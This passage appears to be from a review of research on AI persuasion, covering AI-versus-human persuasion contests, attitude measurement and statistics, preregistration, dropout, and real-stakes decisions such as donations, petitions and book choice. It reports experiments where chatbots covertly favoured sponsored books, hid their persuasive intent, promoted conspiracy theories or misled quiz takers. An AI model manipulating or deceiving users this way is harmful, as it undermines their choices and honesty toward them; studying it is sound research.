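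After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made more factual claims. Their effect compared with a neutral chat was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, and the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. But the debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). About half of the narrowing therefore seems to come from the AI scoring a little lower in Study 2 than in Study 1.

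Eight hours is a short time to change a style that these people had practised for nine years on average. Or perhaps they understood what the AI was doing but could not type fast enough to copy it. The study's other new condition tested this second explanation.

### Slowing the AI down

In the constrained condition, Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for AI messages of 51 words on average, with a wait of about 92 seconds before each one. They took both targets from the debaters' behaviour in Study 1. Without these limits, the AI wrote almost six times as much and answered in less than a second.

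The constrained AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's). The limits had removed the AI's entire 4.2-point lead. Participants rated the constrained AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, but found it more human.

This suggests that the AI won because it could write so much so quickly, not because it understood people better or chose better words. The comparison is not quite even, however, because the limits applied to single messages and the constrained AI still wrote about a quarter more per conversation. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns at 55 words per message, or roughly 350 words, while the coached debaters averaged 4.7 turns at 59 words, or roughly 280. The coached debaters may therefore have been slightly more persuasive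 per word.

Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents. Without personal data, it was not significantly more persuasive than they were. Some of the change from parity in 2024 to a clear lead in 2026 may therefore have come from letting the models write at length. Newer models are probably more persuasive too, but we can't tell from the two studies how much each change contributed, because Salvi's human opponents were ordinary panel members, while the constrained AI in the later study tied with coached champions.

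### Was the contest fair?

Text chat favours faster writers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that speed explains the AI's lead, but they don't consider the lead artificial. Political campaigns send billions of text messages in each US election cycle, and campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on WhatsApp. Writing speed is a real advantage in this kind of persuasion, for a human as well as an AI.

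The AI's lead over human persuaders may not carry over to speech. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds a debater needed to type 54 words, they could have said more than 200. An AI can't speak several times faster than that and still be understood. GPT-4o was less persuasive than a person in OpenAI's 2024 voice test, although newer models may do better. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that speech should be tested separately. They mention studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and good listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. They therefore don't expect the human voice or face to make a large difference by itself.

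The software caused some of the humans' slowness, because it blocked copying and pasting for everyone and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer. The researchers blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, which would have ruined the comparison, but they acknowledge that the rules may have slowed persuaders who could otherwise have used prepared answers. This is plausible, because a debater with eight hours of paid research would normally arrive with notes, and a campaign worker would have a script. Researchers could avoid the problem by letting persuaders upload their own passages before the session, checking these for AI-written text, and letting persuaders insert them with one click.

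The researchers also told the AI to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in the Levers study, but nobody had run a comparable test of strategies for human debaters. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening instead of facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues reply that the humans who relied on facts did no better than the others. That isn't conclusive, since persuaders who chose to rely on facts may have differed from the rest in other ways. The coached debaters are better evidence because they had read the AI's instructions and seen the strategy used in their own conversations, yet still fell 4.1 points short. Knowing the strategy apparently wasn't enough without the speed to carry it out. A campaign that uses AI can look up the best published strategy, so instructing the AI to use it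 makes the test more realistic in that respect.

When the researchers contacted participants again months later, the AI's effect had not faded faster than the humans'. It should have if the AI's long, fast messages had persuaded people by leaving them no time to object. The AI's lead also extended beyond opinions. In a fourth study, it raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

Finally, all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that an AI which beats a stranger may not beat someone people already trust. They also mention experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, none of whom took part. Strangers are the right comparison for a campaign that sends unsolicited messages to voters, but the experiment offers much less guidance about a patient deciding whether to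 follow a chatbot or their own doctor.

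## Measuring attitude change and registering the analysis in advance

The AI's lead over the champion debaters is a difference of a few points in average slider ratings. How much that difference means depends on what question participants answered with the slider, how the researchers turned the ratings into an estimate, and which participants' ratings were missing.

### From the slider to a score

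The simplest measure of attitude change is a single question asked before and after the conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model condensed each description into one sentence. Participants rated the sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), chatted with a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated the sentence again. A single question is quick, but the measurement then depends on its wording. A few of the AI-written sentences stated the official account instead of the conspiracy theory, so the researchers had to reverse those ratings before the analysis.

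Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the answers to three 0–100 questions about the same policy in the Levers study and again in their 2026 comparison with human experts. Averaging helps because people place a slider somewhat haphazardly. If each answer is typically off by 12 points for reasons unrelated to the person's opinion, and these errors are independent, the average is off by only about 12/√3 ≈ 7 points. The gain is usually smaller in practice, since someone in a bad mood may give lower answers to all three questions.

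People near the end of a scale have little room to move. Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 5 points. The researchers therefore picked policies with moderate public support for the first part of the Levers study. In the 2026 comparison, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial ratings and 3.7 points among people with fairly high ones. Hackenburg and colleagues think a lack of room may explain part of this difference.

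### Asking before and after

Many researchers used to ask for opinions only after the treatment. They worried that people asked beforehand would stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or would guess what the study was about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six experiments comparing this design with one that asks both before and after the treatment, and found no significant difference in the estimated effects.

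Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, checked this with 13,163 Americans. They repeated six well-known survey experiments on three panels and randomly varied whether they asked people about each subject once or twice. Asking twice gave a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although most of the differences were not significant. In one of the clearer cases, telling Prolific participants that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support for aid by 11.1 points out of 100 among those asked once and by 6.8 points among those asked twice.

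Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies because it makes the estimates much more precise. Persuasion experiments that ask twice probably understate the effect a little. In the Levers study, participants also had to explain their first rating in writing, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

Researchers can't simply ask people whether they changed their minds. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models that had not been instructed to persuade them. Among those who discussed policy, about 44% said the chat had changed their views, and ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 moved by an average of about one point in either direction. Some of that movement is noise, because people rarely put a slider in the same place twice. People can also overlook real changes. Jordan and colleagues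 note that in one of Clifford's experiments, many students whose answers had changed reported that their opinions had not.

A control group is necessary even when everyone gives two ratings. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions were significantly more spread out after chats about policy, but the increase was not significantly larger than among people who chatted about travel.

### Points, standard deviations and switched sides

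Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings are spread, so they can compare outcomes with different scales. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, for example, uses this method to show anger and other reactions on the same graph.

However, an effect expressed in standard deviations also depends on who took part. Costello and colleagues report that arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, or 1.06 standard deviations, which is very large by psychology's usual conventions. But they admitted only people whose first ratings were between 25 and 75, so those ratings had a standard deviation of only about 11 points. In a sample with a standard deviation of 28, the same 12.1 points would be 0.43 standard deviations.

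The share of people who switch sides is easier to picture, but it depends heavily on where people start. Someone who moves from 48 to 52 has switched sides, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 has not, despite moving ten times as far. In the 2026 comparison, the AI won over 48% of opponents, but that share would probably have been lower if most of them had started near 0.

Similar averages can hide different distributions of change. In the study by Costello and colleagues, the model changed average belief by similar amounts whether it argued for a theory or against it. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Researchers should ideally report the average change in points and show the full distribution.

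### The regression

To estimate the persuasive effect, researchers usually fit an equation like this one:

post = a + b × treatment + c × pre + error

Here pre and post are a person's first and second ratings, and treatment is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the control group. a sets the general level, c describes how strongly the first rating carries over to the second, and the error is the part of that person's second rating that the equation can't predict. The persuasive effect, b, is the average difference in the second rating between people who met the persuader and people who didn't, among those with the same first rating.

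This adjustment corrects for the unlucky shuffle in the four-person example. Ana and Chloe, who started at 30 and 40, met the persuader, while Ben and Dev, who started at 60 and 50, did not. The second ratings averaged 45 in the treatment group and 57 in the control group, so comparing only these ratings gives an effect of −12. But the treatment group had started 20 points lower on average. In that example c is exactly 1, so b = −12 + 20 = 8, which is the correct effect.

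With real data, c is usually below 1. People who give an extreme first rating often do so partly by chance, so their second rating tends to be closer to the average. If c is 0.8, people in the control group who start 10 points above the average finish about 8 points above it. Researchers who subtract the first rating from the second assume that c is 1, whereas the regression estimates c from the data.

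### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect an effect of 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 28. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / effect)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. Without a first rating, the researchers need 2 × (2.8 × 28 / 3)² ≈ 1,366 people per group.

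If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the first explains 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the second. That leaves 36% unexplained, so the researchers need 1,366 × 0.36 ≈ 492 people per group. Even if asking twice reduced the effect by a fifth, to 2.4 points, they would need only 768 per group.

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs. The Levers study found that personal information about the participant made models 0.4 points more persuasive. Under the same assumptions, researchers would need almost 28,000 people per group to detect a difference that small. With 492 per group, an estimate has to reach about 2.1 points to be significant, so any significant estimate of a true 0.4-point benefit would be at least about five times too large.

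Researchers don't always calculate a sample size. For their 2026 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues registered a plan to recruit as many people as the panel, schedule and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders.

### When the same people take part repeatedly

The simple regression treats every conversation as independent evidence. But in the first three studies of the 2026 comparison, the 4,055 persuadees had about four conversations each (16,088 in total, including the neutral ones). Someone who is easily persuaded will probably be easily persuaded in all of their conversations. Each human persuader also talked to many people, and a skilled one would do well with most of them.

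The 19 professional canvassers, for example, held 975 conversations, about 51 each. A simple regression would treat these as 975 independent observations, although the study included only 19 canvassers. If the outcomes of conversations with the same canvasser correlate at just 0.02, the 975 conversations contain about as much information as 975 / (1 + 50 × 0.02) ≈ 490 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be about 40% wider than the one from the simple regression.

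Hackenburg and colleagues used a mixed model to deal with this. It adds a separate adjustment for each persuadee and each persuader to the regression, so that the uncertainty about b reflects the number of people as well as the number of conversations. The model also included the policy under discussion and how many conversations the persuadee had already had. Persuaders in the same group differed little, with a typical standard deviation of 0.7 points, so adjusting for them probably changed little, but the researchers could not have known that in advance.

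By their fourth conversation, repeat participants may have become suspicious, or bored with being persuaded, and a mixed model doesn't solve this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore checked people's first conversations and found that the AI led in those too.

### What preregistration fixes

Researchers can analyse the same data in many defensible ways, and some will produce an impressive result by chance. Suppose the AI's lead is the same for everyone, and researchers test whether it depends on any of 14 characteristics, such as age or education. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%. A researcher who reported only the test that gave a false alarm would seem to have found a real difference between groups.

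Preregistration makes selective reporting harder to hide. A good registration states the hypotheses, the main outcome, the rules for excluding people, when recruitment will stop and which regression the researchers will use. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 participant characteristics in 2026, but they had specified them beforehand and corrected for the number of tests. Two remained significant: the participant's first rating and knowledge of the issue.

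Unplanned results can still be valuable, as long as readers know which ones they are. In the Levers study, the registered analysis of model size covered all models together and found a gain of 1.6 points for ten times more computation. An unregistered analysis of open models with identical conversational training found a gain of 1.8 points, which is arguably the better measure of the effect of size.

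Costello and colleagues registered three of their four experiments. The unregistered one repeated the second experiment with a single change, an instruction to the model to use only accurate arguments. They say they chose this change before collecting any data, but they labelled all the experiment's results exploratory because they had not registered it separately. That label may be stricter than necessary, since they copied the design and main analysis from a registered study. Without a dated record, though, readers cannot verify when they chose the change.

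The same team registered slightly different regressions for its first two experiments, then used the second version for the first three. It reports that the original version gives essentially the same results. For the fourth experiment, the team registered an analysis of changes in ratings that did not further adjust for the first rating, and it marks the adjusted version as a deviation from the registered plan.

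Hackenburg and colleagues did not register the follow-up survey they ran in September 2026, months after their four registered experiments. They reused the registered regressions and replaced only the immediate outcomes with the later ones, so they had little freedom to pick a favourable statistical model. But they could still choose when to recontact participants, and nobody would have expected them to report dull results.

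Preregistration can't make a leading question neutral or an unfair human baseline fair. It also doesn't prevent mistakes such as the miscalculated p-value in Salvi's study of GPT-4 or the stray rows in the 2024 data on conspiracy beliefs. Other people can find such errors only if they have the data and the code.

### Demand effects

Researchers can estimate how large demand effects might be by creating them on purpose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth told some people that the researchers expected high answers and others that the researchers expected low ones. Over 11 standard tasks, the resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Stronger cues shifted answers by 0.6 standard deviations on average, according to *more experimenter demand effects*, a World Bank blog post about the study.

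On a scale with a standard deviation of 28, these figures equal about 4 and 17 points. A weak cue therefore couldn't explain the roughly 13-point effect of the AI persuaders in 2026, but it could explain all of a 3-point effect.

Other tests have found little evidence of demand effects. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) replicated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants. Telling participants the purpose of an experiment left its effects largely unchanged, and even paying them to give the expected answers did not reliably produce demand effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same conclusion from 2,254 people. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

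The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses a less comforting explanation for these results. A researcher named Sood argues that participants may show no demand effects because they aren't paying attention. People who skim the instructions can't act on a hint in them. This matters for persuasion studies because a long conversation holds attention much better than a paragraph in a survey. Participants who follow the arguments closely enough to be persuaded can also work out what the researchers want, so survey experiments may underestimate demand effects in chats.

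The persuasion studies provide some evidence against demand effects. Costello and colleagues found that people whom a model had talked into a conspiracy theory hardly became more willing to post in its favour. If they had only wanted to please the researchers, they should have claimed to be willing to post as well, though fear of public embarrassment could have outweighed that wish. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's effect was still detectable months later, when people had little reason to remember what the researchers had hoped for. But most of the effect had faded by then, so part of the original effect could still have been a demand effect.

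Researchers can also design the comparison so that no group stands out. In the experiment *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), every participant talked to a chatbot, so nobody could identify the treatment group by its task. Comparing AI and human persuaders has a similar advantage because both argue for the same side. Demand effects should therefore largely cancel out unless one persuader makes the study's aim more obvious.

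### People who drop out

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each one. If the participants most annoyed by an AI quit, the results from those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it was.

In the Levers study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after assignment, depending on the part of the study, compared with more than 40% in Boissin's study of conspiracy beliefs. Dropout still differed somewhat between conditions, so the researchers repeated their analyses using each dropout's first rating in place of the missing second one, which assumes that dropouts didn't change their minds. If 3.5% dropped out and the people who stayed moved by an average of 10 points, this lowers the overall average only to 9.65. The assumption may still overstate persuasion, because someone who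 leaves in anger may have moved the other way.

In the 2026 comparison, between 3.5% and 5.0% dropped out. In the first two studies, fewer people left the AI and neutral conversations than the human ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used a method called Lee bounds to check how much this could have distorted the AI's lead. Suppose that 1,000 people are assigned to each type of persuader, and that 980 finish with the AI but only 940 with a human:

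1. The AI group has 40 extra finishers, who might have left if they had met a human persuader. Nobody knows who they are.
2. To get the lowest plausible lead, the researchers remove the 40 people in the AI group who ended up most persuaded. If the AI group's average change was 13 points and these 40 averaged 60, the average for the rest is 11.
3. To get the highest plausible lead, they remove the 40 least persuaded instead. If those averaged −20, the average for the rest is 14.4.

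If the human group moved by 7 points, the AI's lead is between 4 and 7.4 points, rather than exactly 6. In the real data, both bounds stayed above zero, so unequal dropout can't explain the AI's lead. The method assumes that nobody who would have finished with a human left because of the AI. Some people may have left because they found the AI's long messages tiring, but so few dropped out that this is unlikely to have changed the conclusion.

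### Inattentive participants and AI-written answers

The quality of online participants varies greatly from panel to panel. Jordan and colleagues gave people on Prolific and Lucid the same six quality checks and excluded anyone who failed at least two. This removed 38 of about 4,300 people on Prolific and 681 of about 5,550 on Lucid. Prolific's participants are also very experienced. The typical one had taken 30 surveys in the past month, compared with two on AmeriSpeak, a panel that people can join only if they are randomly selected and invited.

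Inattentive participants usually make a persuader look weaker. If a tenth of each group ignores the conversation and answers at random, an effect of 10 points shrinks to 9, and the random answers also make it harder to detect. Costello and colleagues recruited through Cint, a marketplace similar to Lucid, so they required participants to pass attention and bot tests and describe their theory in their own words. A language model then judged whether the description expressed real uncertainty, and people who failed had one more try. The main results hardly changed when the researchers made these criteria stricter or looser.

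All these checks came before random assignment. This matters because a persuader can influence who passes a later check, as probably happened when Ballot's team excluded people who doubted that their partner was human.

Respondents who let an AI answer for them are harder to detect. Jordan and colleagues warn that people who want to earn money quickly can use generative AI to complete surveys. In a persuasion study, one model would then be persuading another, and nobody knows which way this would distort the result. Suppose real people move by 10 points, but 5% of participants are chatbots that agree with everything and move by 40. The estimated effect rises to 11.5 points. If the chatbots instead gave the same rating before and after, it would fall to 9.5.

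Costello's and Hackenburg's teams both disabled pasting in the chat window. That stops the easiest form of cheating, but people can still retype an answer from another screen or have a software agent that controls the browser type it for them. Attention checks probably do little to stop such agents, which may well read instructions more carefully than many humans do. Researchers could repeat part of a study on an invitation-only panel such as AmeriSpeak, where registering many fake participants is much harder, although genuine members could still use a chatbot.

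### What researchers can share

Open data let other researchers check an analysis, but transcripts of persuasive conversations are sensitive. Hackenburg and colleagues published the code for their 2026 comparison, enough data to reproduce every reported result, and 24 example conversations. They withheld the remaining transcripts because the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow researchers to share them with third parties. The conversations often contain personal data, and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model, much as the Levers team trained its reward model.

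The published data include only the measures the researchers computed from the transcripts. Outsiders can therefore rerun the regressions, but for most conversations they can't check whether the software counted the factual claims correctly or whether the persuader argued for its side.

Costello and colleagues instead put all their conversations online publicly, including those in which a model promoted a conspiracy theory. This lets readers see how the model misled people and judge the fact-checking for themselves, but it also helps anyone looking for arguments that work. A compromise would be to remove personal details and publish the conversations without the ratings, so that someone who wanted to train a model on them would not know which arguments had succeeded. However, removing every identifying detail from thousands of frank political conversations would be slow and never completely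 reliable.

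## Measuring decisions with small real stakes

Participants can raise their rating on a slider without acting on it. One person may come to agree more strongly that the government should protect old trees and still do nothing about it. Another may have agreed completely from the start, so their rating can't rise, yet sign a petition for the first time after a conversation. Researchers who measured only ratings would overestimate the persuader's influence on the first person's behavior and miss its influence on the second's.

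Some researchers therefore have participants make a real decision after the conversation and compare their choices with those of a control group. The consequence has to matter to participants but be small enough for an ethics board to accept.

### What participants can lose

| Decision | What the participant can lose | Why a board can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Donating part of a bonus | At most the bonus, which ranged from 50p to £4 in recent experiments | The money comes from the study, and participants keep their basic fee |
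| Signing a petition | Some privacy, because a campaign group gets their name and email address | People do this in ordinary life, and they can stop before the last step |
| Choosing a product | A product they would have liked better | They learn about the steering afterwards and can change their choice |
| Answering a paid quiz | The reward for a correct answer | The loss is small, and they know that their partner may not be helpful |

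The donation task resembles the Common Rule's example of dividing a small sum of cash. Only the petition requires participants to give something they had before the study began. The other designs are therefore easier to approve, but they are also weaker measurements, because people may give away a pound they have just received more readily than one from their own wallet.

### Giving away part of a bonus

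In the fourth study of their 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers chose the charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, and told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

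Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the neutral chat (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0). The canvassers, who had also changed attitudes less than the AI did, raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from very small to more than half of Claude's. The difference between the two effects, 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1), is more reliable.

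The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. Much of Claude's lead therefore seems to have come from larger gifts rather than from persuading people who would otherwise have kept everything. Participants also rated Claude higher on all seven psychological mechanisms the researchers asked about, such as stirring emotions or helping them form a concrete plan to give. The researchers acknowledge that people who feel convinced may rate their partner highly on everything, so these ratings are weak evidence of how Claude succeeded.

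### Signing real petitions

Signing a petition costs no money, but it can reveal the signer's political opinion to an outside organisation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Their two experiments had 8,000 and 9,950 participants.

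Each participant rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it, then chatted with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. The control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Participants who then said they were willing to sign could open the petition's website. The researchers counted them as signing only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation, and pressed the button to sign.

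Talking to the persuader increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also affected several decisions about money and effort:

- In the first experiment, participants donated 4.9% more of their bonus to the organisation.
- They could raise more money for it by clicking the screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click. The persuader added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty.
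- At the end, they could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. People who had talked to the persuader were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation.
- In the second experiment, they were 6.1 points more likely to direct a separate 25 pence to that organisation.

The donation effect is much smaller than the 21.3% of the bonus that Claude raised for Save the Children. The charities, the models and the persuader's task all differed. In the petition experiments, the persuader was instructed to win a signature, and any donation was a side effect. A study that measures an action the persuader never asked for may underestimate how well it could obtain that action.

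### Persuasive ratings and persuasive actions

The researchers also asked whether the versions of the persuader that changed ratings most won the most signatures. In the first experiment, they combined five models with three types of instruction and estimated how much each of the 15 combinations affected support and signing. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05). Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was significant.

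This means that a developer who used ratings to identify the most persuasive model or instruction might pick one that was no better than the others at getting people to act. The conversations still increased both ratings and actions on average.

The correlations are weak evidence for this because they are based on so few points. The usual approximation gives a range for the true correlation of about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first case and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies' effects on the signing rate also varied fairly little, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

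The instruction to provide facts and evidence about the issue, which had worked best in the Levers study, gives a more convincing result. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasive instructions, but raised the share of participants who signed by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second, it was among the best strategies for raising support and the worst for getting signatures. Asking participants to plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through increasingly specific commitments (20.6 points) both got more signatures. Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies worked best.

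In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ratings rose mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Facts can help the first group change their minds, but the second group may never have got round to signing and may have needed a push more than an argument. If so, a board has less reason to fear that participants signed against their convictions.

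Researchers who collect real petition signatures still have to consider the effect outside the study. The model talked to about 6,400 people in the first experiment and 8,000 in the second, and won roughly 2,400 extra signatures for ten petitions. The election studies could offset their effect by having the model argue the other side with half of the participants, but nobody can sign against a petition. A few hundred extra signatures per petition will hardly change national policy, but a much larger study might give some campaigns a noticeable advantage.

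The researchers told the model not to reveal that it was trying to persuade people, and debriefed participants after they had signed. They passed the names to the petition websites without storing them. This protects privacy, but it probably also left the researchers unable to withdraw a signature for someone who regretted it, so participants would have had to contact the campaign group themselves.

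### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a chatbot can favour a sponsor while advising shoppers. Their 2,012 participants, all American readers of e-books, each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each participant saw, so someone who chose without regard to sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

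| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
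| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy column shows the average share of sponsored books among those each participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero. Most of the effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. Chatting by itself made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did not do significantly better than the search page.

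The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so a useful benefit is still possible. The group that saw the labels took part two weeks after the group that did not, so people were not randomly assigned to the two groups at the same time.

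The chatbots often talked down books without a sponsor, either by attaching warnings to them or by describing them in a few flat words. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, but the study did not control when the chatbots did it, so the link may not be causal. Demonstrably false praise was rare, so a fact-checker who looked only for false statements would have missed most of the steering.

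### What the book was worth to participants

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 in cash. Only 30% to 39% kept it, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced participants, because people who had merely given in would have taken the money more readily.

That seems too strong. Around two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most of them can't have wanted the book they chose very much. In the chat groups, each sponsored book was also one of the five titles that best matched the participant's request, so people who followed the chatbot may have given up little. The researchers also chose group sizes to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so they could have missed a moderate loss in how much people valued their books.

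Participants then learned which books had been sponsored and chose again between the book and the cash. In each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. After an ordinary search, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant. Since only the second decision counted, participants could undo some of the harm before it took effect. Other researchers could use this safeguard wherever the final choice can be delayed until after the debriefing.

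Princeton's institutional review board approved the study, and the researchers recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies with deception. After collecting the data, the researchers discovered that they couldn't deliver the books, so they paid people who had kept one its retail price and encouraged them to buy it. Everyone had already chosen by then, so the problem can't have influenced their choices, but people who had taken the dollar received several dollars less than those who had kept their book. A board could reasonably ask researchers to test that they can deliver a promised reward before they recruit anyone.

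### Answers that earn money

Questions about opinions or tastes can't show whether a persuader left people worse off, because they have no correct answers to compare with. The quiz that Liu and colleagues ran with 1,242 people can show this, because its questions had correct answers and quiz takers earned money for giving them. The human persuaders could also earn a bonus, so their interests conflicted with the quiz takers' whenever they had to argue for a wrong answer.

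Each quiz had ten questions, including trivia, trick questions and forecasts, and the software chose the persuader's side at random for each one.

| Quiz takers | Correct when steered to the right answer | Correct when steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it told the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it misled. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points on a set of questions that included personal finance and conspiracy theories.

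Mixing honest and deceptive questions also kept the average loss in earnings tiny, even though the experiment measured a substantial ability to mislead. With five of each, Claude would add 5 × 0.122 = 0.61 correct answers and remove 5 × 0.151 = 0.76, a net loss of about 0.15 correct answers per quiz, though individual participants could do much worse.

Claude's advantage over humans began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because quiz takers became less willing to accept its wrong answers. After quiz takers had kept the right answer with at least 80% confidence while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who had the same experience with a human persuader showed no such drop. Quiz takers may have learned to distrust Claude, but people who know more are also more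 likely to resist in the first place, so the cause is unclear from this comparison.

### From a pound to a serious decision

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donations to Save the Children as consequential behaviour, but concede that they were "low-stakes (a £1 donation)". They say that the AI may be more or less persuasive when the outcome is a vote, a large or regular donation, or compliance with public-health policy. The petition team likewise says that its actions asked relatively little of people, and suggests testing vaccination or dieting. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to electronics or financial products. Liu and colleagues point out that people could change a quiz answer without the social penalties that often make them hold on to a belief.

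Even a precise measurement with small stakes can't by itself predict the effect with large ones. Suppose that everyone has a maximum they would give to a charity, and agrees to any request up to that amount. A conversation could affect it in two ways:

- It adds 50 pence to everyone's maximum. A request for 50 pence now succeeds with everybody, but a request for £500 wins over only the few people whose maximum was already at least £499.50.
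- It raises everyone's maximum by half. A request for 50 pence wins over those whose maximum was between 33 and 50 pence, and a request for £500 wins over those whose maximum was between £333 and £500, who may be a considerable group.

If researchers asked participants only for 50 pence, they would find a persuasive effect in both cases and couldn't tell which one they had measured.

The petition experiments offer a limited test of whether the effect grows with the stakes, because the researchers randomly assigned people bonuses of 50 pence, £1, £2 or £4. The persuader increased donations by 8 pence on average, and by 12 pence among people with the two larger bonuses. If the four groups were equally large, the increase was roughly 5% of the smaller bonuses and 4% of the larger ones, so it grew almost in proportion to the money available. But even the £4 was a gift from the researchers, and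 people may treat their own rent money or savings very differently. AppcoUK's donors gave the charity an average of about £36.50 of their own money. The experiment with the £1 bonus can't show that an AI would beat canvassers at obtaining such donations.

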